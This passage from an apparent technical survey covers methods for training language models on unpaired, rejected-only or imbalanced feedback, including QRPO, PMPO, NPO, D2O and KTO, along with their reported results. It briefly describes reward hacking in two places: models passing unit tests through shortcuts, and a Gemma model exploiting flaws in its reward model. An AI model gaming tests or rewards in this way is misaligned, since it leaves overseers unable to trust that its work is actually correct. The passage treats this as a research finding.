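The K answers should also be a fair sample from the reference model. Picking one good and one bad answer, with α = 1, gives targets of 0.380 and −0.620, which are correct for prompt A. Prompt B would get the same targets, because picking one answer of each kind ignores how rare good answers are there. The correct target for its good answer is 0.918. A fair sample of four answers to prompt B would contain no good answer 81 percent of the time. UltraFeedback's four answers come from various models, so the estimate is only approximate in Chen and colleagues' experiments.

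They trained a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters on those answers and GPT-4's scores for them. On MT-bench, where GPT-4 grades answers out of 10, NCA scored 7.52, DPO 7.34 and KTO 7.12. On AlpacaEval, KTO had a higher win rate than NCA, 91.9 percent against 90.3. A related method, InfoNCA, compares the answers only with one another, so the offset cancels as it does in DPO. InfoNCA beat NCA on both benchmarks, which suggests that estimating the offset did not help most in general chat.

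Fixing the level seems more useful for reasoning. Chen and colleagues also trained Mistral's larger 8×7B model on pairs of solutions to reasoning problems. The model's average score over eight benchmarks fell from 56.3 to 50.1 with DPO and rose to 57.9 with NCA. DPO lowered the probability of the chosen solutions during training, while NCA raised it.

### Changing the reward so that the offset is known

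Quantile Reward Policy Optimization (QRPO), from Matrenok and colleagues, uses the same squared loss as DRO but doesn't need to learn or estimate Z. It replaces each reward with a quantile, the share of the reference model's answers to the same prompt that score no higher. An answer that scores at least as high as 90 percent of them has a quantile reward of 0.9, however easy or hard the prompt is.

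If scores vary continuously, the quantiles of the reference model's own answers are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average of exp(R/β) over an even spread is a simple integral, which gives

Z = β · ( e^(1/β) − 1 )

for every prompt. At β = 0.1, V is 0.77. Answers in the top 23 percent gain probability, and the very best become about ten times as likely. At β = 0.01, only the top 5 percent gain. Matrenok and colleagues saw this in training. In one preference dataset, the chosen answers had an average quantile of about 0.91 and the rejected ones about 0.45. With β = 0.1 the chosen answers gained probability and the rejected ones lost it, but with β of 0.01 or less both lost it. A fixed target for each answer therefore doesn't guarantee that good answers become more likely.

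The method still has to estimate the quantiles before training, by sampling answers from the reference model and scoring them. The error is modest, at most 0.16 with ten samples, because no exponential magnifies it. Matrenok and colleagues used between 1 and 20 samples per prompt. They tested two models on two chat datasets, and in all four combinations QRPO had the highest or joint-highest length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2. Its largest margin over DPO was 49.8 percent to 39.4 percent. They did not run DRO, because it had no public code, or KTO, because they considered it too far from the standard objective. These results therefore can't be used to rank QRPO, DRO and KTO.

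QRPO has also worked on a larger model. *Apertus* (2025), the report on a family of open language models, found that QRPO performed about as well as DPO on the 8-billion-parameter model and better on the 70-billion-parameter one. The developers still used DPO for general preference training in the next generation, according to *Apertus 1.5* (2026).

QRPO can train on one answer per prompt, but it needs a way to score new answers to that prompt, such as a test suite or a reward model. A user's thumbs-up covers only the answer that user saw, so a developer who has only clicks would first have to train a reward model on them.

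Good-or-bad labels cause a second problem even when new answers are easy to score. The quantiles take only two values, so the formula for Z no longer holds. Matrenok and colleagues give a replacement based on how often the reference model succeeds on each prompt, but they leave open how well it works. The transformation also shrinks the difference in reward between good and bad answers when success is rare. On prompt B, a bad answer ties with the 95 percent of answers that are bad, so its quantile reward is 0.95, while a good answer's is 1. With β = 0.1, the best policy for these rewards raises the probability of a good answer from 0.05 to only 0.08. With the original rewards of 0 and 1, the best policy would raise it above 0.99.

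## Learning from rejected answers alone

Some sources of labels produce only rejections. A company may collect reports of offensive answers without asking which answers were good, and a test suite can show that a program is broken but not that it is correct. SFT works with good answers alone. A developer who has only bad answers can train the model to make them less probable, but the labels provide no examples of what it should write instead.

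DRO can't learn from rejected answers alone, because its policy doesn't change when every answer has the same label. Other methods can, and they differ mainly in how they keep the policy from collapsing.

### Unlikelihood training

*Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues, 2019) introduced an early method of this kind, aimed at stopping language models from repeating themselves. When the baseline model always chose the most probable next word, 44 percent of the four-word sequences in its text were repeats, compared with 0.6 percent in text written by people.

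Ordinary training raises the probability of the correct next token. Unlikelihood training adds a penalty for tokens that should not come next. If the model gives such a token the probability p, the penalty is

−log(1 − p)

This is 2.30 at p = 0.9 and 0.11 at p = 0.1, and it reaches zero when the token becomes impossible.

A language model computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary and then converts the logits into probabilities. If the unwanted token has probability p, the penalty lowers its logit with strength p and raises the logit of every other token j with strength p · p_j / (1 − p), where p_j is the probability of token j. Both changes therefore shrink as the unwanted token becomes less likely, and the logits of the most likely alternatives rise the most.

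Welleck and colleagues first penalized every word that had already appeared in the text, except the correct next word. This cut the share of repeated four-word sequences from 44 to 28 percent. They then let the model write its own continuations and penalized the words inside repeated sequences. After only 1,500 of these updates, the share was 6 percent. The model predicted the next word of real text as accurately as before. When both models used a more thorough search for probable text, crowdworkers preferred its continuations to those of the baseline 82 percent of the time.

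The penalty was never used by itself, though. The first stage combined it with ordinary training on the correct words, and about half the updates in the second stage used the first stage's loss. When Rafailov and colleagues used unlikelihood as a baseline for DPO, they also combined the penalty with ordinary training, raising the chosen answer's probability and lowering the rejected one's.

The penalty also has to be applied to each token separately, because −log(1 − p) is practically flat at the tiny probability of a whole answer. An answer of 100 tokens, each with a probability of one half, has a probability of about 10^−30. But a token-by-token penalty also falls on the harmless words in a rejected answer. A word like "the", where grammar makes it 99 percent certain, is pushed down even harder than the offensive word after it.

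This may partly explain the mixed results that Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) report in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*. They trained models with 124 million parameters from scratch, using automatic scores for each sentence or line of the training text. The three goals were to avoid toxic language, personal information and violations of a style guide for Python code. Unlikelihood training considerably reduced toxicity but only slightly reduced the other two problems. It was also by far the most robust method for toxicity, but the least robust for personal information, when an adversary searched for prompts that would provoke bad output.

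It also damaged some abilities. The model trained against toxicity became very inaccurate at predicting the last word of a passage, and the one trained on code scored lowest of any method on a programming test. Conditional training, which puts a "good" or "bad" marker before each piece of text, gave the best overall trade-off. It cut the average toxicity score from 0.0141 to 0.0011 and kept the model's general abilities close to those from ordinary training. Both methods used good text as well as bad, so conditional training does not solve the problem for a developer who has only rejected answers.

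### Why lowering a probability is harder than raising it

SFT minimizes −log π(y|x), which reaches its lowest value, zero, when the answer has a probability of 1. The simplest way to learn from a rejected answer is gradient ascent, which maximizes the same quantity. This quantity has no upper limit, because halving the answer's probability adds about 0.69 whether that probability was one half or one in a billion.

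The gradients show the same problem. This table gives the strength of the downward push on an unwanted token's logit.

| Current probability of the token | Unlikelihood, −log(1 − p) | Gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.999 |

Gradient ascent pushes hardest on tokens that already have very low probability. In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) call the result catastrophic collapse. In their experiments, the model quickly moved away from its starting point, lost its general abilities and began to write gibberish.

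Even a well-behaved penalty doesn't specify where the probability removed from a rejected answer should go. Suppose a policy can write only three answers to a prompt, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and someone rejects the third. The label gives no information about the first two answers, so it seems natural to keep their ratio and aim for 0.625, 0.375 and 0.

If each answer has its own logit, each step of gradient ascent instead lowers the third answer's logit and raises the other two in proportion to their probabilities, so the first answer gains on the second. When the third answer's probability has fallen to 0.01, the first has about 0.78 and the second about 0.21. When it has fallen to 0.0001, the first has more than 0.95 and the second less than 0.05, even though only the third answer was labeled bad.

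In this small example, every penalty that depends only on the rejected answer's own probability moves the model through the same series of distributions. A gentler penalty, such as −log(1 − p), only moves it more slowly. Changing the path requires another term in the loss that depends on the other answers. A real network also shares its parameters between answers, so lowering one answer's probability can also lower the probability of good answers with similar wording.

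### Anchoring the policy to the reference model

Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Negative Feedback, or Positive Feedback or Both*, derive such a term. Their method is called PMPO, after an earlier reinforcement learning algorithm, MPO. It begins with a target policy that keeps the reference model's acceptable answers in their original proportions:

target(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · (probability that y is accepted) / (share of the reference model's answers that are accepted)

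This is also the policy that the usual KL-regularized objective approaches for rewards of 0 and 1 as β shrinks. With accepted answers, a developer could reach it by SFT on those answers. To use rejected answers instead, Abdolmaleki and colleagues replace the probability of acceptance with 1 minus the probability of rejection. If ρ(x) is the share of the reference model's answers that would be rejected, the target becomes

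target(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · (1 − probability that y is rejected) / (1 − ρ(x))

Training should then maximize the average of log π(y|x) over answers from the target. The subtraction splits this average in two:

1/(1 − ρ) · [ (average of log π over all reference answers) − ρ · (average of log π over rejected answers) ]

Apart from a constant, the average over all reference answers equals −KL(π_ref ‖ π). Multiplying everything by (1 − ρ)/ρ, which does not change the best policy for a prompt, gives the objective for rejected answers:

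−(average of log π over rejected answers) − (1/ρ) · KL(π_ref ‖ π)

The left-hand term is ordinary gradient ascent. The KL divergence keeps the policy close to the reference model, but its direction is the reverse of the one in the usual objective. It averages over the reference model's answers instead of the policy's, so it penalizes the policy for assigning low probability to answers that the reference model would write.

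In the three-answer example, ρ is 0.2 and the anchor has a weight of 5. The rejected answer contributes −log π_3 through the penalty and 5 × 0.2 × log π_3 through the anchor. These two terms cancel, leaving 2.5 · log π_1 + 1.5 · log π_2, which is largest when π_1, π_2 and π_3 are exactly 0.625, 0.375 and 0.

The cancellation depends on the weight. With a weight of 4, a term of −0.2 · log π_3 remains, so the objective again has no maximum, and training can keep raising it by making the third answer less and less probable. With a weight of 10, the best policy is 0.556, 0.333 and 0.111, which reduces the rejected answer's probability by less than half.

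PMPO replaces 1/ρ(x) with a single number β for all prompts, so it again uses one weight where different prompts need different weights. On the earlier prompt A, the reference model's answers are bad half the time, so the right weight is 2. On prompt B they are bad 95 percent of the time, so the right weight is 1.05. With β = 2 for both, the best policy for prompt B raises the probability of a good answer only from 0.05 to 0.10. With β = 1.05 for both, prompt A has no stable solution. ρ can't be calculated from a file of rejected answers alone, because the file doesn't record how many answers people accepted. Abdolmaleki and colleagues recommend setting β high enough for stability, and report that the exact value matters little beyond that.

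They tested the method with accepted answers only, rejected answers only, and both. In simulated control tasks, such as making a humanoid figure walk, the policy proposed four actions for each state. A learned value function marked the best two as accepted and the worst two as rejected. All three versions learned the tasks. The version with only rejections needed a β above 1 and could collapse quickly without the anchor, while the version with only acceptances worked equally well with or without it. (The derivation gives a weight of 2 for this setup, since half the actions are rejected. A lower one may have been enough because the reference policy was updated regularly during training.)

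A robot-stacking task used data closer to the unpaired kind, with one recorded action and one label for each state. The recordings covered 140,000 attempts, many of them poor, and only the first 40,000 had labels. The anchor was behaviour cloning, which trains the policy to imitate all the recorded actions.

| Training | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Imitating all recordings | 24 |
| Accepted actions | 27 |
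| Accepted actions, plus imitation | 26 |
| Rejected actions, plus imitation | 77 |
| Accepted and rejected actions, plus imitation | 93 |

Rejections helped far more than acceptances here, because imitation had already taught the good actions and the rejections cancelled the bad ones. Abdolmaleki and colleagues say that they built the dataset to make this effect strong, and that it may be weaker in more natural data.

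They also trained Gemma 2B, a small language model, on 500,000 prompts from real conversations. The model wrote four answers to each prompt, and a reward model labeled two as accepted and two as rejected. Training on rejected answers alone increased the reward if β was high enough, but training on both kinds increased it faster. The model trained on both kinds was also the quickest to exploit flaws in the reward model. Partway through training, GPT-4 began to rate its answers lower even though their reward was high.

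Estimating the anchor for a language model requires answers from the reference model. PMPO therefore needs these answers as well as the rejected ones, although they do not need labels. Abdolmaleki and colleagues compute the divergence exactly over the whole vocabulary at each token of the reference model's answers, and they consider a good estimate essential for learning from rejections.

### Making the penalty fade

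Negative preference optimization (NPO), from Zhang and colleagues, keeps the training data to rejected answers and changes the penalty instead. They designed it for unlearning, which means making a trained model forget particular texts, for example because they contain private information. They start from the DPO loss and drop the term for the chosen answer, leaving

−(2/β) · log σ( −β · r(x, y) )

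averaged over the rejected answers. This is the bad-answer half of BCO's cross-entropy without the reward shift, multiplied by 2/β. The multiplier changes the size of the updates but not which policy the loss favours, so unlearning and preference training arrived at the same formula.

The gradient is that of gradient ascent multiplied by the weight

2 · σ( β · r(x, y) )

With β = 0.1, the weight is 1 at the start of training, where r is 0. It falls to 0.24 at r = −20 and to 0.04 at r = −40. If training on other examples raises a rejected answer's r to 20, the weight grows to 1.76, whereas KTO's push would weaken. As β approaches zero, the weight approaches 1 at every value of r, and NPO becomes gradient ascent.

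A fading weight slows the decline in r but doesn't stop it. Suppose an update with a weight of 1 lowers r by 1. Gradient ascent then reaches r = −100 after 100 updates and r = −1,000 after 1,000. With β = 0.1, NPO reaches about −29 and −53 after the same numbers of updates. Zhang and colleagues prove a general version of this for a simple classifier. The distance from the starting model grows linearly with the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only logarithmically under NPO.

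The main test of NPO used TOFU, a set of questions and answers about 200 invented authors. The researchers trained Llama 2 7B Chat on the full set and then tried to make it forget some of the authors. A statistical test compared the result with a model trained without those authors, and a p-value above 0.05 counted as meaningful forgetting. When the model had to forget 5 percent of the authors, only versions of NPO passed. At 10 percent, the only method that passed and also kept most of the model's general ability was NPO combined with ordinary training on the remaining authors. KTO was among the methods that failed.

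The best results came from adding good text to the rejections. Raising the weight of this good text from 0 to 2 improved both the forgetting and the model's other abilities. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the good text preserves sentence structure while NPO removes the facts. The model trained with both gave fluent but wrong answers about the forgotten authors, whereas models trained with gradient ascent tended to repeat words or write gibberish.

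The TOFU results show that NPO is much more stable than gradient ascent, but not that it leads to better answers. Fluent wrong answers, which would be a failure in a chat assistant, count as a success in unlearning because a model never trained on facts about the author in question would also have to guess.

### Using the model's own answers in place of good ones

In *Negating Negatives*, Duan, Yi and colleagues (2024) discard the answers labelled good, keep only the rejected ones, and have the model generate the answers to compare them with. They do this because the chosen answer in a safety dataset is often only a little less harmful than the rejected one, so training on it can reinforce harmful text. People also seem to identify bad answers more reliably than good ones.

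Their method is called Distributional Dispreference Optimization (D2O). For each rejected answer y_l, it uses K answers that the model wrote to the same prompt. With the settings in their experiments, the loss is

−log σ( β · (average of r over the K answers) − β · r(x, y_l) )

This is the DPO loss with an average in place of the chosen answer's implied reward. The prompt offset cancels, as it does in a pair. The average also acts as an anchor. If the K answers were sampled directly from the reference model, the average of r would estimate −KL(π_ref ‖ π), the anchor PMPO uses.

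In practice, Duan and colleagues added instructions to the prompts, including moral ones, to get varied and relatively harmless answers, so these answers did not come straight from the reference model. They trained Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model, on 14,000 prompts from the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF, with K = 11. Separate reward models scored the trained model's answers for harmfulness and helpfulness, and GPT-4 compared them with the original Alpaca's.

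| Training | Harmfulness | Helpfulness | Wins against Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Alpaca) | 1.36 | −11.86 | |
| Gradient ascent on rejected answers | 1.21 | −12.01 | 20.1% |
| NPO's loss on rejected answers | −0.91 | −13.49 | 34.3% |
| DPO on one human-labelled pair per prompt | −1.02 | −13.39 | 32.4% |
| DPO on the full dataset | −3.16 | −13.28 | 40.2% |
| DPO, own answers against rejected ones | −2.97 | −11.88 | 52.4% |
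| D2O | −4.27 | −13.17 | 61.8% |
| D2O without the instructions | 1.09 | −12.45 | 21.8% |

(A win rate below 50 percent need not mean that a model got worse, because many comparisons ended in ties. D2O without the instructions won only 21.8 percent, but 80.2 percent of its answers were at least as good as Alpaca's.)

Training on rejected answers alone with NPO's loss reduced harmfulness almost as much as DPO did with the same number of human-labelled pairs. This suggests that the chosen answers in those pairs added little. D2O, which replaces them with the model's own answers, reduced harmfulness much more and beat DPO trained on the full dataset, which contains many more human labels.

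But most of D2O's benefit disappeared without the instructions. When Alpaca answered the prompts normally, its answers were often harmful too, so the loss had little to contrast with the rejected ones. The instructions describe a good answer, and D2O trains the model to behave more as if it always had them. Although people labelled only bad answers, the instructions gave the method a source of good ones. Duan and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on these instructions and on the model's ability to follow them.

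D2O also made Alpaca less helpful, as one would expect from labels about harm. In another experiment, Duan and colleagues had GPT-4o select better answers from those that a small model, Phi-3-mini, had written itself. Harmfulness barely changed, from −15.13 to −15.35, but helpfulness rose from −2.16 to 0.78. Rejected answers seem to be enough to remove a fault, but a model needs good examples to learn what people want.

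### Penalizing the policy's current mistakes

A fixed set of rejected answers goes out of date as the policy changes. Once the policy is very unlikely to produce an answer, lowering that answer's probability further achieves nothing useful. Training on fresh answers from the current policy avoids this problem.

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, studied this with mathematics problems, where a program can check the final answer. The model writes several solutions to each problem, and their negative-only method discards the correct ones and pushes down the wrong ones. Averaged over the policy's own solutions, this amounts to minimizing

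Σ π(y|x) over all wrong solutions y

This sum is the total probability of being wrong. It lies between 0 and 1, so unlike log π(y|x), it can't fall without limit. Each wrong solution in a batch still gets the same push as in gradient ascent, but because the batch is freshly sampled, a solution appears less often as its probability falls, and the total push on it shrinks. NPO has to build this shrinking into its loss.

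Zhu and colleagues observe that the average push on a wrong token's logit is p · (1 − p), where p is the probability the model assigns to the token. This push is small when p is near 1, so the logits of common grammatical words in wrong solutions fall only slightly. The unlikelihood penalty, by contrast, pushes on such words with almost full strength.

They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 7,500 training problems of MATH, with eight solutions per problem in each round. For comparison, they trained on correct solutions only, and on both correct and incorrect solutions using PPO and GRPO. The table gives the percentage of problems solved in a single try and at least once in 256 tries. AIME 2025 is a difficult mathematics competition.

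| Training | MATH, 1 try | MATH, 256 tries | AIME, 1 try | AIME, 256 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Correct solutions only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong solutions only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Both, correct ones at one tenth weight | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

On MATH, penalizing wrong solutions, without training on any correct ones, produced nearly all of the improvement in single-try accuracy that PPO and GRPO achieved. It also preserved the share of problems that the model could solve in 256 tries, which fell by almost six points when training used only correct solutions. The AIME results are similar but are weaker evidence, because that competition has only 30 problems and training only on wrong solutions beat GRPO by just one problem at 256 tries.

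The starting model explains much of this, because it could already solve 97 percent of the MATH problems within 256 tries. On almost every problem, some of the probability taken from wrong solutions could therefore go to a correct one. Zhu and colleagues say that the method refines existing knowledge instead of teaching new behaviour. Training on correct solutions concentrates probability on the few that were sampled and leaves less for other correct approaches.

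A second model, Qwen3-4B, shows hidden ability even more clearly. It can write out long reasoning before it answers, but Zhu and colleagues trained and tested it with that mode off. After negative-only training, it scored 94.0 percent on MATH in a single try, close to the 94.5 percent that the original model scores with its reasoning mode on. Training on correct solutions alone brought no improvement.

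Negative-only training may also help a model learn from problems that GRPO has to skip. If a model solves a problem once in a hundred tries, all eight solutions in a group will be wrong 92 percent of the time. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, so a group of eight failures produces no update. Zhu and colleagues removed this subtraction, so all eight failures received a penalty.

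Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, argues that the harm from reinforcement learning occurs on such problems. A correct solution that is rare at the start can disappear before training has sampled and rewarded it often enough. The trained model then does better on a single try but solves fewer problems over many tries. Penalizing failures avoids part of this loss because it doesn't concentrate the policy on whichever solutions succeeded first.

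Even with fresh sampling, Zhu and colleagues saw performance decline noticeably after hundreds of updates on rejections alone. The decline probably comes partly from problems the model can't solve, where training keeps penalizing every solution and the freed probability mostly goes to other wrong solutions. Including correct solutions at one tenth of the weight prevented the decline and gave the best or joint-best results in the table for most numbers of tries.

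*Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025), however, reports that training on only correct or only incorrect solutions damages a model's reasoning, and that the damage grows as training continues. With 32 tries at each problem, a Qwen2.5 mathematics model with 7 billion parameters trained only on incorrect solutions matched one trained with DAPO, another reinforcement learning method, but did not beat it. The paper concludes that negative-only training has an advantage only on certain models. Zhu and colleagues' results don't contradict this, because they tested only Qwen models, which they chose for their strong reasoning.

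The same paper reports that, as a side effect, training on correct solutions made answers shorter, because it reinforced the most direct successful route, while training on wrong ones made them longer. Both studies found that negative-only training kept the model's output more varied.

The choice of wrong answers matters too. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites work by Hamdan and Yuret in which a model learned substantially more from near misses than from random wrong answers. The paper proposes training a separate model to write wrong solutions with plausible reasoning. The policy might actually produce a near miss, so making it less likely frees probability for a better answer. But near misses also share the most text with correct solutions, and a penalty without an anchor or a matching good answer can lower the probability of both.

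### Checks that can only reject

The case for ignoring good labels is strongest when a check can prove an answer wrong but cannot prove it right. A program that fails a unit test is wrong, but one that passes may still have errors the tests do not cover. Rewarding every pass can therefore teach a model to pass the tests by taking shortcuts.

Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, treat answers that pass as unlabelled and train only on the failures. The penalty depends on each failure's probability relative to a reference model. They multiply each update by the share of answers in the group that passed. If six of eight programs fail, the update has a quarter of its full strength, and if all eight fail, there is no update.

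The scaling shrinks the step when most of a policy's answers are failures, because probability taken from one failure is then likely to end up on another, which makes the label less useful. PMPO's derivation instead weakens the anchor on such prompts and lets the policy move further. The goal is to remove all the rejected answers at once and fall back on the acceptable ones, however rare they are. A smaller step is probably safer when there are only a few samples and the check is imperfect.

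Xu and colleagues tested the method with unit tests, checks of logical constraints and language models that judged their own answers. Without a fully reliable check, the method solved more code, logic and mathematics problems over repeated tries than the methods they compared it with.

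## Unequal numbers of good and bad labels

A developer may have ten bad labels for every good one, or the reverse. The good and bad labels can also come from different prompts, as with the chatbot that writes well and codes badly. These two problems need separate corrections, because a dataset with equal numbers of good and bad labels can still have the good ones on one topic and the bad ones on another.

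### Weighting by class size

At the start of KTO training, every example pushes the probability of its answer up or down with the same strength, β/4. With 1,000 good answers and 10,000 bad ones, the total downward push is ten times the upward push. Training then mostly lowers the probability of text that good and bad answers share, such as grammar and layout, because the opposing pushes on it no longer cancel.

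Ethayarajh and colleagues correct for this with the weights λ_D and λ_U. If n_D is the number of desirable examples and n_U the number of undesirable ones, they recommend

1 ≤ (λ_D · n_D) / (λ_U · n_U) ≤ 1.5

With one good answer for every ten bad ones and λ_U = 1, λ_D should be between 10 and 15. The KTO paper used 13.33 in an experiment with this imbalance, which makes the total weight of the good answers 4/3 that of the bad ones. With ten good answers for every bad one, λ_D = 1 and λ_U = 7.5 would give the same 4:3 ratio. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* gives a slightly narrower range for this ratio, from 1:1 to 4:3.

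The range comes from trial and error. On unbalanced samples from three preference datasets (SHP, Anthropic HH and OpenAssistant), a ratio of 4:3 worked best regardless of which class was smaller. On UltraFeedback, 1:1 worked best. Ratios above 1 reverse loss aversion, but Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest a ratio below 1 for tasks such as preventing toxic text.

The UltraFeedback experiment that doubled the weight of the good or the bad answers also tested smaller changes to λ_D, with λ_U fixed at 1. Splitting pairs gives equal numbers of good and bad answers, so the ratio in the formula equals λ_D. HumanEval is a programming test.

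| λ_D | GSM8K | BBH | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 47.0 | 30.5 | 32.2 |
| 0.75 | 52.0 | 50.6 | 30.3 |
| 1.00 | 53.5 | 52.6 | 30.9 |
| 1.33 | 52.0 | 45.4 | 32.8 |
| 2.00 | 43.0 | 45.3 | 32.1 |

A ratio of 1.33, inside the recommended range, did no better overall than 0.75, which is outside it. The two tied on GSM8K, while 0.75 scored 5 points higher on BBH and 2.5 points lower on HumanEval. The evidence for favouring good answers therefore comes from the other three datasets.

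The best ratio probably also depends on how accurate the labels are, because wrong labels weaken a class's total effect on training. Splitting preference pairs into separate good and bad examples labels some decent answers as bad, so a ratio tuned on split pairs may be wrong for a dataset where people labeled each answer separately.

### How few good answers are enough?

To test KTO on unbalanced data, Ethayarajh and colleagues randomly discarded increasing shares of the good answers before training the 7-billion-parameter Llama. They kept all the bad answers and adjusted the loss weights to follow their rule. Even with 90 percent of the good answers removed, KTO beat DPO trained on the complete pairs.

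This shows that KTO does not need a matching good answer for each bad one, since most of the bad answers no longer had one. But the remaining labels still came from comparisons, not from users rating single answers. Discarding answers at random also leaves both classes with the same mix of prompts, which real feedback may not have. DPO was also a fairly weak baseline on this model, since KTO was already significantly better with all the data and no SFT beforehand.

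In a second experiment, Ethayarajh and colleagues used KTO to train Mistral 7B on OpenAssistant with only one answer per prompt, which removed the pairs and cut the training data by 72 percent. GPT-4 preferred the model's answers to the SFT targets 63.1 percent of the time, compared with 60.0 percent for DPO trained on the pairs. Each figure has a margin of error of almost 4 points, so KTO matched DPO but did not clearly beat it. The labels again came from people comparing several answers.

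*Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* reports a similar experiment in which the two classes had equal total weight. The model was LLaDA-8B-Instruct, a diffusion language model, which fills in masked words over several passes instead of writing from left to right. More data of either kind helped, but removing good answers hurt much more than removing bad ones.

Part of that difference may come from the method's reference point, which is the average implied reward of all the answers in the batch. When most answers are bad, the average lies close to the bad answers' rewards. The bad answers then stay on the steep part of the curve and keep having a large effect on the model, while the good answers reach the flat part sooner. The two groups can therefore have unequal effects later in training even if their weights are equal at the start.

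Results were much worse with a more extreme imbalance. *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (2025) describes training Pythia 6.9B on Anthropic HH after discarding 99 percent of one class. The win rates are against the dataset's preferred answers, as judged by the language model DeepSeek-V3.

| Training data | KTO | PRO, initial settings | PRO, best α tried |
|---|---|---|---|
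| 1% of good answers, all bad answers | 22.6% | 5.6% | 57.2% |
| All good answers, 1% of bad answers | 48.3% | 48.9% | 50.6% |

With few good answers, both methods initially produced models that wrote many repeated and meaningless words. Increasing β by a factor of 10 or 100 did not solve the problem.

PRO, the method the paper introduces, has a two-part loss. The first part raises or lowers each labelled answer's probability according to a score. The second, weighted by α, keeps the policy close to the reference model. It also covers text outside the dataset, which it treats as one combined answer, and so limits how much probability can move from the rejected answers to that text. Raising α from 2.5 to 17.5 produced the 57.2 percent in the table, which is higher than PRO's 53.4 percent on the full dataset.

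PRO's scores average zero, so good and bad labels have equal total weight. PRO still failed until α was high enough, so equal weight isn't sufficient when good answers are this rare. Training then resembles learning from rejected answers alone, which also needs a strong anchor to the reference model.

Weighting also works less smoothly when one class is very rare. With one good answer for every ten bad ones, about 5 percent of random batches of 32 contain no good answer. With one for every hundred, 73 percent contain none. Under KTO's rule, each good answer would then have a weight of at least 100. Most updates would only lower the probability of answers, and occasionally one or two good examples would have a very strong effect in the other direction.

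### Training on good answers alone

KTO can also run without any bad answers, but the rule for the weights then no longer applies. Ethayarajh and colleagues compared this setup, with λ_D = 1, to SFT on the same good answers.

| Benchmark | SFT | KTO, β = 0.1 | KTO, β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 57.2 | 57.8 | 57.3 |
| GSM8K | 1.0 | 12.5 | 1.5 |
| HumanEval | 54.4 | 53.2 | 53.7 |
| BBH | 33.2 | 29.5 | 33.4 |
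| TydiQA | 25.4 | 28.0 | 26.5 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 7.2 | 5.5 | 5.3 |
| Average | 29.7 | 31.1 | 29.6 |

With β = 0.1, KTO's higher average comes entirely from GSM8K, where all three scores are very low. On the other five benchmarks it averages 34.8, compared with 35.5 for SFT. These results give little reason to choose KTO over SFT for a dataset that contains only good answers.

### Repeating examples instead of weighting them

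Jung and colleagues balanced the classes for BCO by oversampling, which means showing the model examples from the smaller class more than once. Their version of HelpSteer2 had about 5,600 good answers (38.65 percent of 14,442) and 8,900 bad ones, so balancing them would require showing each good answer about 1.6 times on average.

In principle BCO shouldn't need this, because its formula averages the loss over each class separately, so a class's size doesn't affect its weight. But if a program averages over every example in a mixed batch, the larger class dominates. Jung and colleagues say the imbalance could have made training unstable.

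For a fixed policy, showing an answer 13 times (oversampling) has the same total effect as giving it a weight of 13. During training, the two approaches differ because the policy changes between repetitions. Weighting produces one very large update, while oversampling produces many ordinary updates that shrink as the policy learns the answer. Oversampling also keeps the mix of good and bad answers steadier from batch to batch.

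This steadier mix should help KTO in particular, because a microbatch that contains almost only bad answers can push KTO's estimated reference point down to zero. The disadvantage of oversampling is that it makes each pass through the data longer. With 1,000 good answers and 10,000 bad ones, repeating the good answers to reach a 4:3 ratio more than doubles the number of examples per pass. Neither approach adds information about what a good answer looks like.

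Jung and colleagues report setting λ_U to 1.58 for KTO on the same dataset, roughly the number of bad answers divided by the number of good ones. But λ_U is the weight on bad answers, which were already the majority. With λ_D at its default of 1, the ratio in KTO's rule would be 0.40, so the bad answers would have two and a half times the total weight of the good ones. Setting λ_D to 1.58 instead would have given a ratio of almost exactly 1.

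This may just be a mistake in the write-up. If they did run KTO this way, its weights were far outside the recommended range in the experiment where BCO beat it on all four models.

### When good and bad labels come from different prompts

Suppose the chatbot that writes well and codes badly gets 100 thumbs-up and 100 thumbs-down. Its answers to writing prompts get 80 thumbs-up and 20 thumbs-down, and its answers to coding prompts get 20 thumbs-up and 80 thumbs-down. The totals are equal, so KTO's rule requires no correction. But a classifier that used only the topic would predict 160 of the 200 labels correctly.

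The policy can use the same shortcut. On writing prompts, training pushes up the probability of four answers for every one it pushes down, so it reinforces whatever the writing answers have in common, including faults that appear in both good and bad ones. On coding prompts, training suppresses what the answers have in common, including correct syntax, and moves probability from those answers to text outside the dataset.

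The 2024 version of the BCO paper by Jung and colleagues corrects for this by multiplying the loss of each bad answer by

p(thumbs-up | x) / p(thumbs-down | x)

where x is the prompt. To estimate these probabilities, a small classifier (a logistic regression) predicts from a prompt's embedding, a list of numbers, whether the prompt came from the good or the bad class. It never sees the answers. If it predicts perfectly by topic, the example works out as follows.

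| | Writing | Coding |
|---|---|---|
| Good answers | 80 | 20 |
| Bad answers | 20 | 80 |
| Weight of each bad answer | 4 | 0.25 |
| Total weight of bad answers | 80 | 20 |

Good and bad answers now have equal weight within each topic, so the topic no longer helps predict the label. The policy has to learn from differences between answers to similar prompts.

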